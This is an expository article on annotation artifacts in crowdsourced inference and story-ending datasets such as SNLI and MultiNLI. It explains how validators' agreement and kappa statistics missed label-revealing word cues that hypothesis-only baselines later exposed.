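# Annotation artifacts that human validation missed in crowdsourced language datasets

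## The datasets, the people who checked them, and the cues found later

Annotation artifacts are patterns that people leave in a dataset when they write its items. They let a program find the right answers without the reasoning the items call for. In 2017 and 2018, researchers in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language, found such patterns in several large, widely used collections of test questions. Crowd workers had written the questions, and other people had checked the answers and mostly agreed with them.

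### Two kinds of test item

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how one sentence, the premise, bears on the truth of another, the hypothesis. The solver chooses one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral otherwise. Here "follows" means that a sensible reader of the premise would take the hypothesis to be true, even if a logician could find a gap.

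Each label describes how a hypothesis relates to its premise, so a hypothesis alone can't be labelled. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, illustrates this with the hypothesis "Two children are swimming in the pool." A premise about two boys swimming in the pool entails it, a premise about two women in the pool contradicts it, and Tsuchiya calls it neutral when the premise is about two girls playing basketball.

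The label for the basketball pair depends on a convention that a dataset's builders have to fix in advance. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both report the same sinking, but both can be true if they report different ones. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues settled this for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) by having both sentences describe a single photograph. Under that rule, Tsuchiya's basketball pair would probably count as a contradiction, since a photo of a basketball game is not a photo of a swimming pool.

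Researchers cared about NLI because it involves so much of language, including word meaning, negation, quantity and ordinary knowledge of the world. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) quotes Yoav Goldberg's view that solving the task perfectly would take human-level understanding of language. A high score on an NLI dataset therefore looked like evidence of broad language understanding.

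In multiple-choice reading comprehension, the solver similarly reads a passage, usually with a question, and picks the right answer from a short list. *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Story Cloze Test, a version with no question, in which the solver reads four sentences of a story and chooses between two endings. In one item, a college student called Karen gets a new roommate, who invites her to a concert in a nearby city. Karen gladly goes, and the show is thrilling. The two endings are "Karen became good friends with her roommate" and "Karen hated her roommate." The first is right because of the concert, but the second would fit plenty of other stories about roommates. Mostafazadeh and colleagues wanted the answer to depend on the story in this way, and wrote that ideally nobody could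 answer such an item without reading it.

### Writers and validators

Before SNLI, hand-labelled inference datasets were small. Those from the field's long-running series of shared challenges had fewer than a thousand examples each, too few to train a neural network from scratch. SNLI has about 570,000 sentence pairs. Its builders reached that size by crowdsourcing, paying about 2,500 people small sums to do small tasks on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. For the Story Cloze Test, 282 people wrote the endings, earning an average of ten cents an item.

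Some of these workers were writers. An SNLI writer saw the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and had to write three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. In the instructions' example, the original caption described two dogs running through a field, and the new captions were "There are animals outdoors" (true), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (possible), and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (false). So the writer knew the label of each new caption, or hypothesis, before writing it. Poliak and colleagues call datasets of this kind elicited, and contrast them with datasets whose builders produced the sentence pairs automatically and hired people only to label them. Writers for the Story Cloze Test also knew the label in advance, since each had to write one right ending and one wrong ending for the same four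 sentences.

After the SNLI pairs were written, validators checked a sample of about a tenth of them. Each pair in the sample went to four validators, who read the premise and hypothesis together and each chose a label. With the writer's own label, that made five votes. A label with at least three votes became the gold label, the answer that the dataset records as correct, and 98% of the checked pairs got one. In the Story Cloze Test, validators rated whether whole five-sentence stories made sense, and the builders kept only the clear-cut cases.

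Researchers usually judge this kind of checking by agreement, which is how often independent people give the same item the same label, often corrected for matches expected by chance. Tsuchiya explains that assessing a dataset's quality directly is difficult, so researchers used majority votes to improve the labels and agreement to judge how reliable they were.

### One item, read twice

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) shows three hypotheses, one for each label, for the SNLI premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock."

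A validator reads each hypothesis against that caption. "There are at least three people on a loading dock" is an entailment, because one woman and two men make three. "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" is neutral, because she is selling them but the caption gives no motive. "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" is a contradiction, because selling means taking money. She may not have made a sale yet, but most people would still accept the label. All three labels look right. To reach them, the validator has to do a little arithmetic, separate what the caption states from what might merely be true, and know something about what selling involves. SNLI was meant to test this kind of reasoning.

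A classifier trained on hypotheses alone doesn't see the caption about the two men on the dock. It has only the three hypotheses and the associations between words and labels in several hundred thousand earlier ones. The phrase "at least three people" gives no exact count, and "least" is one of the words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI, apparently because writers who needed a safely true sentence often replaced an exact number with a vague one. "To help provide for her family" is a purpose clause, which is an easy way to add a plausible detail that the caption leaves open. That hypothesis is also the longest of the three, and long hypotheses in SNLI tend to be neutral. "Not taking money" contains a negation, which is associated with contradiction. A classifier that followed these associations would label all three hypotheses correctly.

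Gururangan and colleagues picked this item because it shows all three patterns at once, which few items do. Even the words that best predict the label are not very frequent in SNLI, so a classifier needs many of them to do well across the whole dataset.

### Artifacts, cues and shortcuts

Gururangan and colleagues use the term "annotation artifact" for patterns like these, which come from the way researchers framed the task for the writers and predict the label without the intended reasoning. A cue is a single predictive feature. For example, "sleeping" is a cue for contradiction in SNLI because most of the captions describe people doing something, and saying that those people are asleep contradicts almost any such caption. Some cues predict the label with near certainty. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports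 a count of word pairs in NLI data in which "nobody is" occurred only in contradictions.

A cue can have a good linguistic reason behind it. According to course slides from Stanford University (2020), negation is the tricky case because denying something is the best way to contradict it. The slides still count the link between negation and contradiction as an artifact, because someone could build a dataset in which negation went with the other labels and human readers would have no trouble with it. In the bamboo item, for example, "not taking money" would have been an entailment if the premise had been about a woman giving her sticks away.

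A shortcut is a way of reaching the right answer without the reasoning the item calls for. An example from *BenchMarker* (2026), a paper on flaws in multiple-choice tests, shows why deciding what counts as one takes care. A model is shown four answer options (Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can) but not the question. It might pick the can because the can is the only drink, which is a shortcut. Or it might reason that the other three do not degrade, guess that the question was about recycling, and answer that question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) concludes that a good score from the options alone is not enough to show that a dataset allows shortcuts. Poliak and colleagues had made a related distinction for NLI between a model that uses world knowledge and one that has picked up statistical quirks of the data.

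The cues in the bamboo item are on the wrong side of that line. Getting from "to help provide for her family" to the label neutral takes knowledge of how writers behave when asked for a caption that might be true, and thinking about loading docks doesn't help.

Researchers look for shortcuts with a partial-input baseline, a model trained and tested with part of every item missing. (A model that gets the whole item is a full-input model.) The NLI version is the hypothesis-only baseline. Researchers train a model to predict the gold label from the hypothesis alone, then test it the same way on new hypotheses. They compare its score with the score from always choosing the most common label, which in SNLI is right about a third of the time because the three labels are almost equally common. If solving the items requires the premise, the two scores should be close.

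With multiple-choice tests, researchers hide the question or passage and show only the options. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports a clear negative result from this method on 1,655 four-choice items from Swiss university law exams. Each option only refers to numbered statements in the question (for instance, "i und iii"), so the options give almost no information on their own. Two language models that had done well from the options alone on another legal test scored 22.8% here, slightly below the 25% expected by chance. With the questions restored, they scored 64% and 81%.

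### From release to discovery

SNLI came out in 2015 and the Story Cloze Test in 2016. In 2017 Schwartz, Sap and colleagues showed in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* that a simple classifier could choose between the two story endings without reading the story, nearly as well as the best system at the time. Cai, Tu and Gimpel independently got about the same result. Three papers on hypothesis-only models followed in 2018, from Gururangan and colleagues, Poliak and colleagues, and Tsuchiya, with accuracies on SNLI between 63% and 69%. In *Natural Language Inference*, his slides for a Stanford course, Potts credits a student, Leonid Keselman, with observing in a 2016 course project that hypothesis-only models are strong.

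People who had built SNLI helped expose its weakness once someone had a method for detecting it. Potts is one of SNLI's four authors. Samuel Bowman, its first author, also co-wrote the Gururangan paper, as did Roy Schwartz and Noah Smith, who had both worked on the story endings.

Researchers have since applied the method to new datasets. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces an NLI dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only scores of 21% to 29%, below the one-third expected from random guessing. But *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* reports that recent models still answer modern multiple-choice benchmarks from the options alone, and do so better than earlier models, though some of that success comes from inferring the missing question.

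The older datasets are puzzling because the people who checked them agreed on the answers, and the answers were mostly right. Gururangan and colleagues state explicitly that artifacts do not make any particular example incorrect. Yet a program could solve a large share of the items without comparing the two texts, which was the task the datasets were built to test. Bowman and colleagues had taken the high agreement as a sign that SNLI would pose "a challenging but realistic machine learning task", but the items that a classifier could label without the premise were much less challenging than they looked.

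The only evidence that the validators never noticed the cues is the absence of any report from them. In *A large annotated corpus of entailments and contradictions*, a set of slides about SNLI, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues mention discarding roughly 100 pairs that someone had marked as problematic during writing or validation. The faults they list are data-entry errors, bad source captions and English that nobody could interpret, with no complaint that the wording gave away the label. The builders did see some repetition in what the writers submitted, and the slides record about ten updates to the workers' FAQ page "to discourage overly regular data". But neither the SNLI paper nor the Story Cloze paper describes anyone asking the validators about patterns across items, so a validator could have noticed that sleeping people kept turning up in the false captions without any record of it.

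## What the validators were asked and what their agreement measured

Bowman and colleagues asked SNLI's validators only to label each sentence pair. They wanted to use the labels to measure the quality of the corpus and to provide reliable answers for the pairs on which other researchers would test their models. Neither purpose required validators to judge how the writers had worded their hypotheses.

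### The procedure in SNLI and MultiNLI

Validators saw finished pairs in batches of five. They were given instructions much like the writers' and a link to a similar FAQ page. The format came from SICK, a smaller inference dataset released in 2014.

Bowman and colleagues at first admitted Mechanical Turk workers with very good approval records, but still found random guessing in an early batch. They deleted it and restricted the task to about 30 workers they trusted. This was a sensible precaution against carelessness, and it probably worked.

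A gold label required three of the five votes, and the writer had one of them, so two validators who agreed with the writer were enough to confirm the writer's label. To overturn it, three of the four validators had to choose the same alternative. If no label got three votes, the pair stayed in the released corpus with a dash instead of a gold label, and the builders left it out of their own experiments.

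Validators checked all 20,000 pairs in SNLI's development and test sets, which researchers used to score models, but only about 37,000 of the training pairs. The remaining training pairs, about 93% of the training set, had only the writer's label.

*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) repeated the procedure for the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MultiNLI). The premises in its 433,000 pairs come from ten kinds of American English, including phone conversations, travel guides, fiction and government reports. Four workers relabelled each development and test pair. The researchers labelled one percent of these pairs themselves and paid workers a $1 bonus each time their label matched.

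There was reason to expect lower agreement this time, because SNLI's rule that both sentences describe one photograph is hard to apply to a government report. After some piloting and discussion with the workers, the results were almost identical to SNLI's.

| | SNLI (56,951 pairs) | MultiNLI (40,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| All five labels match | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| Individual labels that match the gold label | 89.0% | 88.7% |
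| Individual labels that match the writer's label | 85.8% | 85.2% |
| Gold label is the writer's label | 91.2% | 92.6% |
| Gold label differs from the writer's label | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| No gold label | 2.0% | 1.8% |

In both datasets, 98% of pairs received a gold label by a three-vote majority. Five people choosing among three labels at random would produce such a majority on 63% of pairs, but they would all agree on only about 1%. The 58% of pairs with unanimous labels is therefore much better evidence than the 98% that the validators were responding to what they read.

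### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement can be misleadingly high when one label is common. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, gives the example of marking the places in a scientific text where a gene gets a new name. Only about 200 of the text's 19,000 words belong to such passages. Two annotators who each marked 200 words, with no words in common, would still agree on 98% of the text.

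The usual remedy is a coefficient that compares the agreement people reached with the agreement that chance would produce. Bowman and colleagues used Fleiss's kappa, which works for more than two raters:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Here $A_o$ is the observed agreement and $A_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the agreement achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance. Kappa is 1 if everyone always agrees and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts. For $I$ items and $c$ raters, with $n_{ik}$ raters giving item $i$ the label $k$, and $n_k$ votes for label $k$ overall, the two parts are

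$$A_o = \frac{1}{I\,c(c-1)}\sum_i \sum_k n_{ik}(n_{ik}-1), \qquad A_e = \sum_k \left(\frac{n_k}{I\,c}\right)^2$$

(The name causes some confusion. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, call the same coefficient multi-pi, because Fleiss in fact generalised an older measure called pi and not the original kappa.)

The SNLI paper prints five randomly chosen items with all their votes, enough for a small worked example. Each item's five voters form ten pairs, and the last column shows how many of those pairs chose the same label.

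| Hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man is sleeping | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 of 10 |
| Two men are smiling and laughing at the cats playing on the floor | 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 of 10 |
| A man is driving down a lonely road | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 of 10 |
| Some men are playing a sport | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 of 10 |
| A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 of 10 |
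| Total | 7 | 7 | 11 | 39 of 50 |

Observed agreement is 39/50, or 0.78. Chance agreement is how often two people would agree if they ignored the items and picked labels at random in the proportions of the bottom row. They would both pick entailment (7/25)² of the time, and adding the squared proportions of the other labels gives about 0.35. Kappa is then (0.78 − 0.35)/(1 − 0.35), or about 0.66.

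For SNLI as a whole, kappa was 0.70. The three labels are about equally common there, so chance agreement is about one third, and a kappa of 0.70 means that two voters on the same pair matched about 80% of the time. Bowman and colleagues also report kappa for each label: 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. Neutral is plausibly the hardest to agree on because it can be confused with either of the others. The pair about the woman with the umbrella received all three labels. The premise describes her as "smiling" and "costumed", and voters had to decide whether smiling means she is happy and whether the costume could be a fairy's.

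These values are only decent by the field's convention. Artstein reports that computational linguists generally accept coefficients above 0.8 as reliable, and somewhat lower ones in some circumstances. Bowman and colleagues thought their kappas were probably conservative because they had a large pool of annotators who did very unequal amounts of work. They attributed the remaining disagreement partly to crowdsourcing and partly to real uncertainty about what follows from an everyday sentence.

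*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of a set of SNLI and MultiNLI pairs whose majority label had won only three of the five original votes. SNLI's development set of 10,000 contained 1,514 such pairs, or roughly one in seven, according to *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses the new labels to test whether a model's probabilities match the spread of human opinion. *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* argues more generally that some disagreement reflects real ambiguity in a text and shouldn't count as error. This is a fair criticism of the gold labels, but it has no bearing on the artifacts, because labels from people who read both sentences can't show what someone could work out from only one.

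### Two claims in one inference

Bowman and colleagues inferred from high agreement that SNLI would be a challenging task. They conflated the claim that people who read both sentences in a pair will reproduce its label with the claim that a solver must read both sentences to find the label. SNLI could be a challenging test of inference only if both claims were true.

The validation was a good test of the reproducibility claim, but it didn't test the claim about needing the whole pair, because every validator saw both sentences on every item. The people who rated stories for the Story Cloze Test also saw the whole story. Testing whether the premise matters requires something like a hypothesis-only baseline.

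Kappa is calculated from counts of votes, without using the text of the items. Suppose someone had edited SNLI before validation, ending every entailed hypothesis with a full stop, every contradictory one with an exclamation mark, and every neutral one with no punctuation. SNLI's writers already punctuated erratically, so validators would have had little reason to care. They would have cast more or less the same votes, and kappa would still have been about 0.70. Yet a program that looked only at the last character of each hypothesis would have recovered the writer's label every time.

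Kappa's correction for chance does not help either. It subtracts the agreement two people could reach without reading anything, by guessing each label in proportion to how common it is. It does not account for how well a program could predict the label from half the item.

SNLI's real cues were subtler than punctuation, but the worked example contains one of them. The premise describes a man inspecting a uniform, the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping", and all five votes were correctly for contradiction. The item counts as perfect agreement, yet "sleeping" is the best-known giveaway word in the dataset. A writer who wants a definitely false caption has good reason to choose one that nobody could dispute, and a blunt contradiction that fits many premises is also easy for a classifier to learn. In cases like this one, the same choice may have produced both the high agreement and the cue.

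MultiNLI gives some direct evidence that agreement is a poor guide to difficulty. Its agreement figures are within about a point and a half of SNLI's on every line of the table. Yet when Williams and colleagues trained ESIM, one of the strongest neural models of the time, on each dataset, it scored 86.7% on SNLI and only about 72% on MultiNLI. They were more careful than the SNLI paper, since they inferred difficulty from the models' low scores and used agreement only to argue that bad labels hadn't caused those scores. But like agreement, the score of a model given both premise and hypothesis doesn't show whether the model needed the premise.

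A few months after SNLI's release, its first author tagged 100 random test pairs by hand and reported in *The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited* (Bowman, 2016) that 47 of them required ordinary knowledge of the world. To get from "A girl makes a snow angel" to "A girl is playing in snow", for instance, a reader has to know how people make snow angels. This is closer to the right question than agreement is, but it describes how a person gets from the premise to the hypothesis. It doesn't show whether the label can be reached another way. Bowman also found a few writing habits that went with a single label. All three hypotheses that merely said there is or are some X were entailments, and all four that added a qualifying prepositional phrase were neutral. These numbers were too small to support much of a conclusion.

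### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory has long distinguished reliability from validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

For data that people label by hand, the relevant kind of reliability is reproducibility. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, describe it as a test of whether different observers produce the same data when given common instructions. The observers have to work independently and should be the sort of people one could find elsewhere. SNLI's validation fits this description reasonably well, but its closed group of about 30 trusted workers may not be interchangeable with another 30. The writer's vote was also not an independent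 reading of the finished pair, because the instructions had assigned the label before the writer composed the sentence.

Artstein and Poesio explain that if different people consistently give similar answers, they have probably understood the guidelines in a similar way and will go on applying them consistently. Williams and colleagues likewise concluded that MultiNLI's annotators "agreed on a single task definition". Nobody could trust the labels without such consistency, but Artstein and Poesio warn that "achieving good agreement cannot ensure validity", since two people can share a prejudice and both be wrong.

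That warning is about wrong labels, but SNLI's labels were mostly right. The dataset was not valid as a test, because a high score on it did not show the ability that the researchers cared about. Agreement shows that labels are reproducible. For the dataset to be a valid test, the labels must also be correct, and a solver who skips the reasoning must be unable to predict them. SNLI failed that last condition, which the textbook warning doesn't cover, and this is perhaps why people who knew the textbook well could still miss the problem.

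In an invented example from Artstein, two annotators sort 100 questions and 100 statements from a conversation into requests for information, offers and assertions. "Would you like some tea?" might be an offer or a request for information, and "You need milk in your tea" might be an offer or an assertion. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a close relative of Fleiss's kappa), is 0.06 on the questions alone and 0.19 on the statements alone, so they can barely tell offers from requests or assertions. When the questions and statements are pooled, alpha rises to 0.70, the same figure as SNLI's kappa. It is high only because the annotators can tell a question from a statement, which anyone can do from the form of the sentence. Nobody has shown that SNLI's validators relied on surface form in this way, and there is no particular reason to think they did. But the example shows that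 a respectable coefficient is compatible with very different explanations of what the labels depend on.

### Human accuracy as a ceiling

Researchers also used agreement to estimate the best score a model could reach. This practice is older than crowdsourced datasets. In *Rule Writing or Annotation*, seven people who had been marking simple noun phrases for a training set each marked 100 more sentences, and their scores against the official answers ranged from about 84 to 93 out of 100. The paper treats those scores as an effective upper bound for any system trained on the same people's work. Bowman and colleagues made the same argument about SICK, writing that its 84% agreement between annotators "likely represents an approximate performance ceiling". The best system on SICK had already reached 84.6% by then.

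Researchers used human accuracy as a ceiling and called the gap between it and a model's accuracy headroom. Williams and colleagues said they built MultiNLI partly because SNLI lacked headroom, with the best models within a few points of human accuracy. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) then measured human accuracy on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks that includes MultiNLI. For most tasks, Nangia and Bowman drew 500 random test items, gave workers 20 practice examples, collected five labels per item and scored the majority vote. On MultiNLI, people scored 92.0% on genres found in the training data and 92.8% on other genres, while BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, scored 86.7% and 85.9%. *SuperGLUE* (2019), the harder successor to GLUE, also used the majority vote of five workers as its human standard.

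It is possible to derive a limit from agreement more rigorously. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) starts from the fact that the true label of an item may be unknown, and asks how accurate the average annotator could be, given how often annotators match each other. If two people are each right with probability $p$, and one being right makes the other no less likely to be right, then both are right at least $p^2$ of the time. When both are right they agree, so their agreement can't be lower than $p^2$, and $p$ can't exceed the square root of their agreement. The paper's general formula for $K$ annotators, where $\ell_i$ is annotator $i$'s label, is

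$$\mathcal{U} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} P(\ell_i = \ell_j)}$$

The sum includes each annotator's agreement with himself or herself, which makes the bound a little looser. With five voters and SNLI's 80% pairwise agreement, the bound is about 92%.

Models exceeded these marks. The Stanford NLP Group's page *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus* lists several systems above 89.0% by 2018 and one at 93.1% in 2021. The 89.0% was the rate at which individual labels matched the gold label, and it was inflated because each person's vote had helped choose the gold label. The gold label is a majority vote, and a model trained on half a million examples can predict the majority better than any one voter does, so 89.0% was not an upper limit for models. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) cites an earlier result of the same kind, in which models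 scored 67 on a task where people scored 57.

The more serious problem is that scores below the human ceiling can overstate how well a model does inference. A test score counts matches with the gold label, whether the model gets them from the word "sleeping" or by comparing the two sentences. On SNLI, always choosing the most common label is right about 34% of the time, and human accuracy was 89%. The best hypothesis-only model of 2018 scored 69%, nearly two thirds of the way from 34% to 89%. Anyone who measured progress by the distance to human accuracy would have counted that entire gain as progress in inference.

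In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) object to claims that models had beaten people at language understanding. One objection is that systems can find spurious correlations between the training and test items, and so give the right answer without clear evidence for it, while the people in the comparison can't. They also object that the human score on one SuperGLUE task came from only 3% of the test items, and that workers on another dataset earned about $3.60 an hour.

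Comparison with human agreement is still the right evidence for claims about reliability. In its section on "a human ceiling", *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) reports that four people scored 168 images with a Fleiss's kappa of only 0.35. The automatic judge matched the human majority better than any two of the people matched each other. The paper concludes that replacing the judge with a fifth person wouldn't make its measurements more reliable.

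Results on WNLI, one of the GLUE tasks, suggest that a human score reveals little about how an answer can be reached. WNLI is a small inference dataset derived from puzzles whose writers deliberately excluded statistical cues that a simple program could use. Nangia and Bowman found that people scored 95.9% on it, slightly better than on MultiNLI. BERT scored 65.1%, and no system on the leaderboard had beaten the strategy of always giving the most common answer. The missing cues may not explain all of BERT's difficulty, because WNLI has only 634 training examples, and BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI fell to about 62% when Nangia and Bowman trained it on just 500. The human scores on the two datasets were within a few points of each other and did not indicate that one would be so much harder than the other for a model.

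## How inference items could be solved without the premise

The cues in SNLI entered the data when workers wrote the hypotheses, before any validator saw them. Each hypothesis only had to fit a label the writer already knew. It didn't have to be difficult or differ in style from other hypotheses with the same label.

### Writing to a label

In an invented example, a worker sees the caption "A man in a red hat plays a guitar on a street corner" and has to write one sentence that is true, one that might be true, and one that is false. The worker can write the true sentence by replacing the guitar with something more general: "A man is playing an instrument." The sentence that might be true can add a motive, such as earning money for the rent. The false one could be "The man is sleeping." All three are good answers, and each uses a method that works for thousands of other captions. Gururangan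 and colleagues suggest that workers adopted methods like these to write quickly.

Bowman and colleagues noticed that hypotheses tended to be only as long as a clear label required, around seven words. Their FAQ page told workers not to reuse the same sentence for many captions, but workers could still reuse an idea, for example by writing "The man is sleeping" for one caption and "A woman is asleep in bed" for another. Poliak and colleagues observe that the procedure "does not guide, nor incentivize" workers to think of less obvious examples.

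SNLI's instructions also gave annotators some patterns to follow. Their example turned "Two dogs are running through a field" into "There are animals outdoors", which drops the number and generalizes both the dogs and the field. "Animal" and "outdoors" were two of the five words most strongly associated with entailment in the whole dataset. The example's neutral caption added a purpose, "to catch a stick", and purpose clauses became a sign of neutral hypotheses. Its false caption put the pets on a couch. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, counted "couch" 477 times in the hypotheses for a sample of about a third of SNLI's training premises, and 81% of those hypotheses were contradictions.

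This looks like imitation, but nobody tested that by collecting SNLI again with a different example. The best evidence that workers imitate instructions comes from other datasets. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 of them, mostly for question answering. For each, they found the most common word pattern in the examples shown to workers and searched the finished dataset for it. On average, the pattern appeared in 73% of the examples and about 61% of the items that workers wrote. In one dataset about time, all the example questions on duration used the words "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions, although "What is the duration of" would have worked as well. In five datasets, the pattern was more common in the workers' items than in the examples. For two datasets, the researchers also compared items that workers wrote with and without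 seeing examples, and the pattern was much rarer without them.

In SNLI, each example sentence belonged to one label, so a worker who imitated the sentence about animals outdoors only in the field for true captions left a clue to the label. Most of the other patterns are not cues of this kind, because a phrase like "how long" doesn't reveal the answer to a question.

Imitation of the example can't explain every cue, because "sleeping", "nobody" and "cat" all signal contradiction but don't appear in it. Gururangan and colleagues attribute "cat" to the many photographs of dogs, for which a cat is the obvious wrong animal. Individual habits may also contribute. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) found that an item's language often reveals which worker wrote it, and warned that datasets in which a few people write most of the items are especially prone to this bias.

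### Which words went with which label

Gururangan and colleagues measured the link between words and labels in the training data with pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\textit{word}, \textit{class}) = \log \frac{p(\textit{word}, \textit{class})}{p(\textit{word}, \cdot)\, p(\cdot, \textit{class})}$$

Here "class" means the label. The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would occur together if they were independent. PMI is zero for a word that carries no information about the label. With three equally common labels, a word that occurs with only one of them has a PMI of log 3, or about 1.1, with that label.

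Without smoothing, pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a word and a label overrates rare words. In Poliak and colleagues' counts for SNLI, "opposing" occurs five times, always in an entailment, while "sleeping" occurs 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions. "Opposing" has the higher PMI, 1.10 against 0.97, though five occurrences could easily be luck. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to each word-label count. Applying this correction to Poliak and colleagues' counts lowers the PMI of "opposing" to 0.03 and that of "sleeping" to 0.36.

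The top words in the resulting lists fit the recipes. Entailments have general nouns such as "animal" and "instrument", and vague quantities such as "some" and "various". Neutral hypotheses have adjectives that add a detail the premise leaves out ("tall", "sad", "popular"), superlatives ("first", "favorite", "most") and the word "because". Contradictions have negations and words like "sleeping" that clash with many captions. "Naked", for instance, rules out any description of clothes.

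In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) used a simpler measure. They took the hypotheses containing a given word or phrase and calculated the share with a particular label. Their phrases could contain gaps, shown here as dashes.

| Label | Words in SNLI | Phrases in SNLI | Words in MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | outdoors 79%, instrument 74%, animal 69% | "A – – outdoors." 96% | Several 55%, various 54% |
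| Neutral | vacation 91%, winning 90%, favorite 89% | "tall human" 99.7% | also 69%, dangerous 63% |
| Contradiction | Nobody 99.7%, No 96%, cats 93% | "dog – sleeping" 98% | None 85%, never 79% |

Single words predict entailment less reliably than they predict neutral or contradiction. MultiNLI's cues are weaker than SNLI's, and its strongest single-word cues are mostly negations. Its workers wrote from five sets of instructions, with examples suited to each kind of text, and its premises are far more varied than SNLI's photo captions. Workers can contradict nearly any premise by adding "never" or "no", including one from a government report, where a stock answer such as "everyone is asleep" wouldn't work.

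The length of a hypothesis is also a cue to its label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailments have seven or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Adding a plausible detail to make a hypothesis neutral also makes it longer, while deleting details from the premise shortens it and safely keeps it true. Some workers apparently did little more than delete words, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of hypotheses with other labels.

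Even the word "sleeping" occurs in only 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions, so researchers had to train a model on all the cues to measure how well they predict labels together.

### Predicting the label from the hypothesis

For their hypothesis-only baseline, Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a sentence as a collection of words and pairs of adjacent words. It was right on the following percentages of test items:

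| | SNLI | MultiNLI, genres seen in training | MultiNLI, new genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 34.3 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
| fastText, hypothesis only | 67.0 | 53.9 | 52.3 |

The choice of classifier made little difference. Gururangan and colleagues got similar results with two other classifiers, and Tsuchiya reached the same conclusion about SNLI with Naive Bayes, one of the simplest methods.

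The 2015 SNLI paper came close to testing whether the hypothesis alone could predict the label. It includes a simple classifier with six types of feature, one of which recorded every word and every pair of adjacent words in the hypothesis. fastText used nearly the same information three years later. The 2015 classifier scored 78.2% with all six types, but the paper gives no score for the hypothesis features alone. Testing those features separately would probably have revealed the problem before SNLI came out.

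Poliak and colleagues adapted a neural network from InferSent, a competitive NLI system, into a hypothesis-only model and ran it on ten NLI datasets. Two were elicited (SNLI and MultiNLI), five were judged, in which people only labelled the pairs, and three were recast, which a program converted from data for another language task. The table lists the datasets by size, with accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Labelled pairs | Type | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
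|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 550,000 | elicited | 34.3 | 69.0 |
| MultiNLI (seen genres) | 425,000 | elicited | 35.5 | 55.5 |
| SPR | 150,000 | recast | 65.4 | 86.6 |
| FN+ | 150,000 | recast | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| JOCI | 30,000 | judged | 57.3 | 62.6 |
| SciTail | 25,000 | judged | 60.0 | 66.6 |
| SICK | 10,000 | judged | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | 10,000 | judged | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| ADD-1 | 5,000 | judged | 85.3 | 85.3 |
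| DPR | 3,400 | recast | 50.0 | 50.0 |

SNLI shows by far the largest gain, but the table doesn't support the conclusion that only label-first writing creates cues. The four datasets with no gain are also the four smallest. On each of them the model gave every item the most common label, possibly because it had too few examples to learn anything else. Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that features such as negation strongly predict the labels in SICK, one of these four. A low baseline score is weak evidence that a dataset is free of cues, as Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber argued in 2019.

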